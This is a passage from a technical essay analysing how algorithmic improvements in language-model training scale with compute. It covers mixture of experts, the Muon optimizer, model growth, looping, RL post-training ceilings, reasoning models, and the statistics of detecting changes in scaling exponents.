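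Forethought argues from the same two studies that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale-dependent innovations. Moving a sevenfold gain into that category would raise their share from 88 to about 97 per cent. But that would exaggerate how much the gain owes to growing compute, since on Krajewski and colleagues' figures most of it is already present in small models. Researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could still have obtained it, provided that the chips had enough memory. (The multiplier counts only arithmetic. Tian and colleagues' mixture of experts stores 17.5 billion parameters, almost three times as many as the dense model it matched.)

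### Muon and other optimizers

AdamW adjusts the size of the update for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. An update to a matrix has components in many independent directions, and a few of them usually dominate. Muon makes all the components roughly equal in strength, so the network also learns along directions in which the weights would otherwise change slowly.

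Researchers disagree about whether Muon's advantage holds as models grow. In a 2025 study that Ramani and Jain cite, Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up over AdamW fell from about 1.4 in small models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Shikai Qiu, Zixi Chen and others found a steady gain of about 1.4 between roughly 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the hyperparameters carefully. Ramani and Jain also cite Liu and others (2025), who report that Muon matches AdamW with 52 per cent of the compute, a multiplier of 1.9.

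An optimizer's constant advantage can appear to shrink with model size if its hyperparameters are scaled poorly. In the standard Transformers that Chen and colleagues trained with Muon for their model-growth study, the best learning rate fell roughly as N^(−0.8), so a model ten times larger needed a learning rate about six times lower. A researcher who keeps the small model's learning rate will therefore train the large model at too high a rate and get a worse result. If the best learning rate changes faster with size for Muon than for AdamW, this mistake will hurt Muon's results more, and its measured multiplier will fall as models grow, even though the multiplier would stay constant with proper tuning.

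Tuning may not be the whole explanation, though. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked with Qiu, compared the optimizers again with a separately fitted token budget for each. When they made models wider at a constant depth, Muon's advantage over Adam stayed the same. When they increased width and depth together, as developers normally do, the advantage shrank. They suggest that Muon may be less effective in deeper networks, in which case its advantage would shrink with scale even if both optimizers were well tuned.

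None of these studies found that Muon's advantage grows, which counts against applying Ramani and Jain's regression experiments to language models. Their stand-in for Muon had a size exponent of 0.308, compared with 0.163 for their stand-in for AdamW. If real networks behaved this way, Muon's multiplier, measured in parameters, would roughly triple each time the AdamW model became ten times larger, which would be obvious even in noisy experiments.

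Wang describes another result that favours a constant gain. Volkova and others (2026) predicted the loss of larger models more reliably when they gave every optimizer AdamW's exponents and fitted only a constant rescaling for each. Equal exponents are therefore a useful assumption over the range they tested, but the result doesn't prove that the exponents are exactly equal, because fitting fewer numbers often makes a forecast more stable.

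A different kind of exponent does change sharply with the optimizer. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 160 million parameters in their base version and varied the width of the feed-forward networks up to eightfold. They measured how many directions each network uses to represent tokens. Their measure, "hard rank", is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ is the variance along each direction. It equals the full width when the variance is the same in all directions and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates.

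For rare tokens, the hard rank grew in proportion to width to the power of 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Doubling the width therefore increased the number of directions in use by about 36 per cent with AdamW and roughly doubled it with Muon.

These exponents can't replace α in a scaling law, because they relate rank to the width of one part of the network, whereas α relates loss to training compute. A network that uses more directions may not predict better, since the extra directions may carry little information about the next token. Jha and Reagen found that AdamW, with longer training, could match the loss of some variants of Dion, another matrix-based optimizer, even though the ranks remained very different. The exponent for AdamW is also imprecise, because the fitted power law explains only about two thirds of the variation in rank. The result may help explain how Muon works, but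 it doesn't show whether Muon steepens the loss curve.

### Networks that grow during training

Chen and colleagues make the most direct recent claim of a changed loss exponent. They divide a Transformer's layers into an opening, a middle and a closing part. In their best design, each token at first passes through two middle blocks. When roughly a quarter to a third of the training tokens remain, they copy these blocks so that each token passes through four, and the copies then learn separately. This increased their largest model from 35 layers and 5 billion parameters to 53 layers and 7.4 billion parameters.

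Their design also includes a "boundary operator". In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. The total grows across the layers, so later layers change it proportionally less. The boundary operator rescales the total between the parts and adds back the output of the opening layers.

Chen and colleagues trained each design at seven or eight sizes, with training compute from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They tuned the base hyperparameters, the number of tokens per parameter and the learning-rate rule separately for each design. The comparisons isolate the contribution of each change.

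| Design, compared with the standard Transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP | Growth per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers at the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 | None |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | 6% |
| Boundary operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 | 6% |
| Boundary operator, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | 9% |
| The same, with all middle blocks sharing weights | 1.12 | 1.36 | 10% |

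Depth alone gives a small constant gain. The boundary operator and growth each make the multiplier rise, and growth helps even without the operator. The savings also appear in training time on the researchers' own chips.

Their explanation is that standard training wastes some of the network's depth, and more of it in larger models. They tested how many layers contribute to a prediction by decoding the running total after each layer. In the deeper networks at 10^20 FLOP, the prediction had largely settled by layer 20 without the boundary operator and by layer 24 with it. When they increased only the width and kept the depth at 11 layers, the operator's advantage stayed constant instead of rising, as this explanation predicts. Growth would reduce a different kind of waste. A network learns simple patterns first and may not need its full depth until late in training, so running all the layers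 from the start uses compute too early.

The difference in exponents is small. On FineWeb, a collection of web text, the fitted exponent is 0.1113 for the standard Transformer and 0.1168 for the growing one. On FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content, the exponents are 0.1095 and 0.1146. The statistical error of each FineWeb exponent is below 0.001, and it is reassuring that the gap is about the same on both datasets. But the fits give both designs the same irreducible loss, and they cover only a hundredfold range of compute.

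Poor tuning can exaggerate a gain in exponent as well as hide one. When Chen and colleagues kept each design's small-scale settings at every size, the growing and looped networks looked better than they did with properly scaled learning rates. The fixed settings hurt the standard Transformer most, because its best learning rate changed fastest with size. An experimenter who doesn't scale the learning rate could therefore report an improved exponent that is partly an artefact.

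The 1.8-fold advantage at 1.2×10^21 FLOP also needs care, because it relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard Transformer. The growing model, trained on FineWeb-Edu, had a loss 0.03 below its own forecast. Judging by the two designs' published losses and exponents, a 1.8-fold advantage corresponds to a loss gap of roughly 0.05 at this scale, so the forecast error was more than half the size of the effect. The error favoured the growing model, but the standard Transformer's curve might be wrong by as much in the same direction. Training a standard Transformer with the same compute would show whether the gap really widened.

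The projected advantage of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP follows from the exponents. An advantage of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP that grows by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute reaches 2.7 after five such increases. The projection depends on this growth rate holding up to a hundred thousand times more compute than the measured frontier reaches, in networks far deeper than any in the study.

Earlier work on growing networks gives some reason for caution. Chen and colleagues cite Du and others (2024), who found that stacking copies of trained layers gave a 50 per cent speed-up, and Liew and Kato (2025), who found that a base model benefits less from further pretraining the longer it has already trained. Chen and colleagues choose when to grow the network jointly with the token budget, which avoids part of this second problem. Most earlier studies tested only one or a few sizes, so they couldn't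 measure an exponent.

### Why growth does not explain the comparison with GPT-3

Chen and colleagues also report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matches the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, with about 20 times less compute. Their model scores 0.387 on CORE, a set of 22 reasoning, knowledge and language tasks, and GPT-3 13B scores 0.385. GPT-3 13B used 2.3×10^22 FLOP, about 19 times as much as their model.

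On a logarithmic scale, growth and the boundary operator together account for about a third to two fifths of this factor of 19. According to Chen and colleagues' fitted curves, their standard Transformer would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing one to reach the scores of the various GPT-3 models. Dividing 19 by these values leaves a factor of roughly 5 to 8, which the standard Transformer would gain over GPT-3.

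The rest presumably comes from other changes since 2020, such as better training text, Muon and newer network components. According to the fitted curves, the growing network would need 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same scores if it trained on text from FineWeb instead of FineWeb-Edu. The GPT-3 score is also an estimate from a separate evaluation, and Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as indicative.

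### Looping on fresh and repeated text

Looping adds depth to a network without adding parameters. On fresh text, looping alone gives no growing advantage. Chen and colleagues found that the best number of passes was between one and two at every budget. A network that looped its middle layers twice had a multiplier of about 1.10 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.26 at 10^20, almost the same as a network with the boundary operator and a single pass. They cite an even less favourable study by Schwethelm and others (2026), in which more layer reuse always led to worse results among networks of equal depth.

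The result changes when training text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models ten times over on the same 100 million tokens. Larger models began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. Additional passes through the same parameters postponed this. The researchers' explanation is that memorisation depends on how many parameters a model stores, not how many times it applies them. The best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Looping needed 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss of the conventional method, whose regularisation was tuned for each model size.

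This advantage depends on how often the text repeats. When the researchers used 250 million tokens four times, the best number of passes stayed near one or two. Looping may therefore become more valuable if compute grows faster than the supply of text, but a developer with enough fresh text would gain little from it.

Wang cites a stronger result for a looped mixture of experts, whose middle layers run twice. It had a steeper compute-optimal frontier than an unlooped model with nearly the same total parameters and arithmetic per token. But the two models differed in width, number of experts and attention set-up, so the comparison doesn't show that looping caused the steeper frontier.

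### Built-in symmetry

The clearest case of an architecture that changes the scaling exponent is outside language modelling, in neural force fields, which predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule or material. If the molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an equivariant network guarantees it by design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026) found that equivariant networks have better exponents for parameters, data and compute.

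Sharma and Kaplan's geometric theory suggests why. In it, the compute exponent is about 2/d, where d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Rotation in space accounts for three of these. If a problem had 13 in total, a number chosen only for illustration, a network that needed no examples of rotation would have to cover only 10, and the exponent would rise from 0.154 to 0.20. The multiplier would then grow by a factor of 1.7 for every tenfold increase in compute, close to the rate for the Transformer over the LSTM. Exact knowledge about a problem could therefore be worth more as training runs grow.

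### Filtering whose benefit fades

Data methods can show the opposite trend. Forethought cites the study *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering the training text improves performance at small compute budgets but helps less as compute grows, until the best policy is not to filter at all.

This could happen because larger runs exhaust the filtered text. If developers have a trillion tokens of web text and keep the best tenth, they have 100 billion filtered tokens. A small run that needs 20 billion tokens can use only filtered text and gains from its quality. A run that needs a trillion would have to use each filtered token ten times. A model learns less from repeated tokens than from new ones, and at some point it would gain more from the rejected text than from another repetition.

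Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite, that the benefit grows with scale, but it assumes that the pool of available examples grows faster than the training set. The two claims are compatible if the supply of text determines which one applies. Chen and colleagues compared FineWeb with its filtered version, FineWeb-Edu, without repeating any text, and the filtered version had a roughly constant advantage on CORE. A laboratory that chooses its filter using small experiments could therefore choose one that is too strict for its largest run, unless those experiments repeat text as often as the largest run will.

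### The measurements side by side

For the newer language-model methods with enough published figures to calculate it, the multiplier grows by at most about 15 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Method | Scale tested | Multiplier | Trend as scale grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 64-fold expansion (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 2×10^19 FLOP | 20 at 10^20 and over 40 beyond 10^25, both extrapolated | Grows 7–15% per tenfold increase |
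| Mixture of experts, 3.1% of experts in use (Tian and colleagues) | Tuning from 3×10^17 to 3×10^20 FLOP; one test at 5×10^21 | Over 7 | Grows as a power of compute |
| Muon against AdamW (Wen and colleagues) | Up to 1.2 billion parameters | 1.4 falling to 1.1 | Shrinks |
| Muon against AdamW (Qiu and others) | 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | About 1.4 | Constant |
| Boundary operator (Chen and colleagues) | 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP | 1.12 rising to 1.25 | Grows 6% per tenfold increase |
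| Model growth with boundary operator (Chen and colleagues) | 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP; one run at 1.2×10^21 | 1.30 rising to 1.55; 1.8 at 1.2×10^21 and 2.7 at 10^25 by extrapolation | Grows 9–11% per tenfold increase |
| Looping on text repeated ten times (Chen and colleagues) | 100 million distinct tokens | 2.2 at the best conventional loss | Best number of passes rises |
| Equivariance (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh) | Neural force fields | Depends on scale | Grows, through better exponents |
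| Data filtering (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*) | Small to large compute budgets | Above 1 at small budgets, below 1 at large ones | Shrinks |

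## Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

Most of the multipliers so far compare methods by how well they predict text, so they miss the gains from reinforcement learning (RL) and from longer reasoning at run time. Developers train reasoning models by applying RL to tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and programming. Gundlach pointed out in an online discussion that his study and Epoch AI's both cover innovations from 2012 to 2023, which leaves RL out. According to Epoch AI's review of published estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, none of the estimates fully captures training after pretraining, and there is too little public data on the compute used for that training to work out a trend.

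In a typical set-up, the model attempts each problem 16 times and a program marks every attempt right or wrong. The training software subtracts the average mark for that problem from each attempt's mark, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

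### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R, the share of attempts that are correct:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and C is the compute spent on RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B and C_mid together describe efficiency. The values of R₀, A, B and C_mid are specific to one model trained on one set of problems.

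Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). In most runs, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 others. They first tested individual changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

| Change | Ceiling | Efficiency |
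|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO) instead of DAPO | Rises by a large margin | Not the main effect |
| Room for 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 | Rises | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Rises | Slower at first |
| A larger model, a mixture of experts | Much higher | Passes the 8-billion model with a sixth of its RL compute |
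| Generating new attempts without waiting for each update to finish | About the same | Much better |
| Different ways of rescaling the marks | About the same | About the same |

These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and reverted one component at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings hardly changed, and most of the differences were in efficiency. Reverting to the DAPO loss, for example, left the ceiling about the same and lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

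Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest, with a ceiling of 0.645. For the mixture of experts, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extend a single run by a factor of two or three in compute, which is easier than predicting a large run from separate small ones. They also require a stable recipe, and the original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested similar forecasts and found that their reliability varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

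### Why a higher ceiling differs from a higher exponent

When C is far above C_mid, the curve simplifies to R ≈ A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. The gap between R and its ceiling A then shrinks as a power law in C, just as the reducible loss does in pretraining. A corresponds to the irreducible loss E, and B to the scaling exponent α.

If two methods have the same starting point and ceiling but different values of B, the compute multiplier is proportional to C^(1 − B_old/B_new), as with two pretraining exponents. With B_old = 1.77 and B_new = 2.01, it grows by about 32 per cent for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The old method can still reach any pass rate below the shared ceiling with enough compute.

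A single compute multiplier can't describe the difference between two methods with different ceilings. Suppose the old method has a ceiling of 0.52 and the new one has a ceiling of 0.61, and both start at 0.20, with a B of 1.7 and a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours. The multiplier is about 1.2 early in training, 1.4 when the new method has used 2,000 GPU-hours, and 3.4 at 3,800. Beyond about 4,200 GPU-hours, the new method's pass rate is above 0.52, so the old method can't match it with any amount of compute.

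This resembles a lower floor in pretraining, except that the pretraining floor depends mostly on the text, while in RL even the precision of the arithmetic moved the ceiling. An RL method can therefore be scale-dependent without changing its exponent, and the method with the lower ceiling may look better in a short test, as happened with small batches and short outputs.

But fitted ceilings are sensitive to the choice of curve and data. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a plain power law to the first half of their largest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Leaving out a little more of the early data changed this to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run levelled off. Researchers can only check a ceiling this way if they train long enough to approach it.

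### What reasoning was worth

The tenfold estimate for reasoning models mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. A similar comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave a factor between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. The extra training for reasoning probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute.

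The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and other improvements may have arrived between the two. The gain also varies by task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest reasoning, the multiplier was four times as high on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including one for creative writing, showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models do best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and benchmarks tend to consist of such tasks, so the average probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

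Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to the additional training and to longer reasoning at run time. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of about 3. Reasoning reduces the training compute needed to reach a given score but increases the compute needed for every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended reasoning multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60. A model pretrained with ten times the compute under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and use about 3.2 times as much compute per token.

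In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare the gains from RL training with those from reasoning at run time. Matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning typically took 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord argues that such large increases were feasible only because developers started with very little RL compute. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. Its RL compute could therefore grow about 27-fold before it equalled pretraining compute. By Ord's ratio, that increase would improve performance about as much as reasoning five times longer. Better RL methods could change that ratio.

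### Does reinforcement learning need a strong base model?

None of these figures shows whether the value of RL rises with the size of the pretraining run. One argument that it does is that RL can only reinforce successes that the model already produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 1.6 per cent of the time. That rises to 15 per cent at one in 100 and 81 per cent at one in ten. A weak model therefore uses most of its RL compute on groups from which it learns nothing. Forethought adds that small models reportedly level off far below larger ones, and that RL at too small a scale doesn't teach a wide enough range of behaviours, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

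The most direct support comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes early attempts at RL on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and DeepSeek moved to models with between 32 billion and 671 billion parameters. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that most were not significantly better than the original.

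Other small models did improve with RL. DeepScaleR, one of the versions in that retest, made robust gains, and Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, which greatly improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16,000 GPU-hours of RL. Their own 8-billion-parameter model improved steadily on the 2024 AIME, although it is hardly larger than the one that failed for DeepSeek. They had trained it on worked examples of reasoning before RL. *CoScale-RL* (2026) collects more of these examples for the problems a model can't solve, then starts RL on those problems once the model can solve them. If there is a threshold, it seems to depend on the model's success rate on the training problems, which a developer can raise without using a larger model.

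Researchers dispute whether RL teaches a model new solutions or only makes it choose more reliably among those it could already find. If it only does the latter, pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics. On most tests, the trained models scored higher than their base models in a single attempt but solved fewer problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent in single attempts and from 34 to 51 per cent in 1,024. This shows that RL can help on tasks where success is rare. But the model was trained on mathematics, where it presumably succeeded more often, so the result isn't a counterexample to the threshold argument.

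### Varying pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same RL method to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The failure rate fell roughly as a power of RL compute at every size, with no sign of a threshold. The exponent rose with model size but levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

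These exponents need careful interpretation. A failure rate that follows a pure power law falls toward zero, so the formula assumes that every model's success rate has a ceiling of 1. If smaller models have lower ceilings, as Khatri and colleagues' comparison suggests, their curves will flatten sooner and their fitted exponents will be lower. Tan and colleagues also used models that were already pretrained, so they couldn't vary the amount of pretraining separately from model size.

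In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both pretraining and RL, testing 36 combinations on chess, where small models can learn enough for experiments to be affordable. Their models had between 20 million and 680 million parameters. They pretrained the models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

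Within the tested range, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly fixed number of percentage points to a model's score. The gain was larger for models pretrained on more games (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of tokens) and slightly larger for bigger models. RL did little for weakly pretrained models. As the total compute budget grew, the best share to spend on RL also grew, from 5 to 32 per cent for the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics when they applied RL to 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

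This is the best available evidence that pretraining and RL reinforce each other. It suggests that the value of RL increases gradually, since even the 20-million-parameter chess models benefited. But a gain in percentage points doesn't determine the compute multiplier, which depends on how much additional pretraining would produce the same gain. Going from 40 to 50 per cent may take much more pretraining than going from 10 to 20, or much less. The trend also depends on how hard the test is. The strongest models were close to a perfect score on easy puzzles, so their measured gains from RL were smaller.

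### What a clean test would need

A clean test of whether the benefit of RL depends on scale would start with one family of models pretrained on the same data at several compute budgets, each divided well between model size and amount of training text. Researchers would apply RL to each model, with settings tuned separately, until its performance neared its ceiling. They would also pretrain larger models without RL to find how much compute pretraining alone needs to match each result. The benefit would depend on scale if the ratio of that compute to the total compute used for the matching RL-trained model changed from the smallest models to the largest.

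The accounting would have to include all the compute RL uses. Generating the attempts takes much of it, and judging them can too when the judge is another model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the compute used for judging when it compares ways of dividing a fixed RL budget. The researchers would also have to give all models the same allowance for reasoning at run time, or report results at several allowances, because otherwise gains from longer reasoning would look like gains from better training.

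How performance is scored can affect whether it is predictable at larger scale. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained game-playing agents and found that average game scores did not extrapolate well to larger runs. They then treated each game level as a match between two agents, won by the one with the higher score, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rose smoothly enough to forecast results at up to 100 times the compute. But in one of their two games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they doubt that scaling laws exist for every task.

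Forethought says that much of the value of RL probably lies in helping models with tasks unlike those they trained on, and that nobody has proposed a clear way to measure this. Results on existing tests conflict. Tan and colleagues found negligible gains outside mathematics, while Cheng and colleagues found that when two models trained on the same problems, often one improved on other subjects and the other got worse.

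Such a test would also require a lot of compute. Applying two RL methods to models at four pretraining budgets, with 16,000 GPU-hours for each run, would take 128,000 GPU-hours excluding pretraining, more than Khatri and colleagues' largest run. A test using chess would need far less, since 2,000 steps of RL on a 50-million-parameter model take about 160 GPU-hours, but the result might not carry over to language.

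## Whether small experiments can detect a change of exponent

Small experiments might be enough to recognise a method that improves the scaling exponent, because pretraining loss is easier to measure precisely than the gains from RL, and a team can train hundreds of small models for the price of one large one. But a better exponent changes the loss only slightly over a narrow range of compute budgets, and poor tuning distorts the loss most in the smallest models.

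### How large the difference is

Suppose a team compares the two methods from the earlier example, with exponents of 0.10 and 0.11. Taking logarithms turns each scaling law into a straight line with slope −α:

ln(L − E) = ln a − α·ln C

The team trains each method at five budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and each measured reducible loss has an independent random error of 2 per cent. The standard error of a fitted slope is s/√S, where s is the error of each measurement, here 0.02, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of ln C from its mean. If neighbouring values of ln C are Δ apart, the deviations are −2Δ, −Δ, 0, Δ and 2Δ, so S = 10Δ².

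- **Two orders of magnitude of compute.** Neighbouring budgets differ by half an order of magnitude, so Δ is 1.15 and S is 13.3. Each exponent has a standard error of 0.02/3.64 = 0.0055. The difference between two exponents has a standard error √2 times as large, 0.0078, so the true gap of 0.01 is about 1.3 standard errors.
- **Four orders of magnitude.** Δ doubles, the standard error of the difference halves to 0.0039, and the gap is about 2.6 standard errors.

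If the true gap between the two exponents is 1.3 standard errors, the team would measure the wrong method as steeper about one time in ten, and would find a gap significant at the 5 per cent level only one time in four. If the true gap is 2.6 standard errors, the team would find a significant gap about three times in four.

Doubling the range of compute, counted in orders of magnitude, improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of runs. Extending the range upward by two orders of magnitude means the largest run needs a hundred times as much compute, while extending it downward by the same amount adds almost none. Including very small models is therefore the efficient way to detect a small difference in exponent, provided that they follow the same law as larger ones.

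### When the floor is unknown

The calculation assumes that the team knows E, the irreducible loss, but in practice researchers have to estimate it from the same runs. Raising the assumed E subtracts the same amount from every reducible loss. That amount is a larger share of the small losses at big budgets, so the fitted line becomes steeper. The trend also bends slightly, but over two orders of magnitude the bend is too small to detect with errors of 2 per cent. Estimating E therefore raises the standard error of a single exponent from 0.0055 to about 0.08, nearly as large as the exponent itself.

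The table repeats the calculation with E as an extra unknown, using a linear approximation. It gives the gap of 0.01 in standard errors.

| Floor | Two orders of magnitude | Four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Unknown, same for both methods | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Unknown, separate for each method | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If both methods have the same floor, an error in estimating it changes the slopes of both lines almost equally and mostly cancels out when they are compared. But if the floors may differ, five runs per method are almost useless for detecting a gap of this size. A small experiment therefore gets most of its statistical power from assuming a shared floor, which it can hardly test.

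### How Kaplan's rule went wrong

The best-known failure of small-scale extrapolation involved a different exponent, the one that describes how the best model size grows with compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* put it at 0.73, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found about 0.50. By then, developers had used the higher figure to size GPT-3 and several later models, which were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

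In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the error and then removed its causes one by one. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, with compute budgets between about 10^16 and 3×10^19 FLOP.

| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
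|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting compute, which understated the compute of the larger models by about 10 per cent and that of the smallest by about 90 per cent.

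Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, the best amount of training text was close to this or below it, so getting past the warmup meant training small models for longer than they should have been. Once budgets were large enough to get past the warmup, the best amount of text grew only slowly, and it seemed that nearly all additional compute should go to bigger models.

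The last correction is to the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. With batches of half a million tokens, small models got only a few hundred updates. Smaller batches helped, but only after Porian and colleagues changed the setting that controls how long the AdamW optimizer averages past squared gradients. Their original value worked badly for small batches and hid the trend they were looking for.

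Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team didn't adapt to the length of each run. Adapting the schedule changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the fully tuned set-up reached 0.50 even with a constant learning rate after warmup.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found much of the explanation by calculation. Kaplan's team excluded embeddings from the parameter count. The embedding table grows in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly as width cubed, so the table is a large part of a small model and a negligible part of a large one. From the published sizes of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, Pearce and Song estimate that

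total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each. Pearce and Song then simulated the experiment Kaplan's team would have run if Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula were true, with models from 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters. The simulated runs gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with a later correction of them. In a check on five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters, the same training runs gave 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

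Pearce and Song attribute most of the discrepancy to counting, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments counting accounts for 40–50% of it. Porian and colleagues were explaining Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, whereas Pearce and Song were explaining 0.73, the value after an adjustment for oversized batches. The adjusted value leaves less for tuning to explain. Even so, Pearce and Song's own exponent rose from 0.49 to 0.58 when they used a single learning rate for all five models.

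### The same mistakes in the loss exponent

How parameters are counted also affects α, the exponent used to compare methods here. Pearce and Song start from a corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' law, with an exponent of 0.178. Without changing how the models are trained, they get 0.069 when they leave embeddings out of the count, restrict the models to Kaplan's sizes and fit a power law without a floor. That is close to the 0.057 that Kaplan's team reported.

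Mistuning has an equally large effect. In Porian and colleagues' runs, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets and by very little at the largest. At 10^16 FLOP, 0.5 is about 13 per cent of the reducible loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If the five-scale experiment described above starts at that budget and covers two orders of magnitude, an error of this size in the smallest run alone raises the fitted exponent by about 0.02, twice the gap the experiment was meant to detect. A method will therefore appear to scale better if it is merely harder to tune at small scale.

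Poor extrapolation was a useful warning sign that the runs were not fully tuned. Only the fully tuned runs followed a power law with a floor that extrapolated well. Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted trend.

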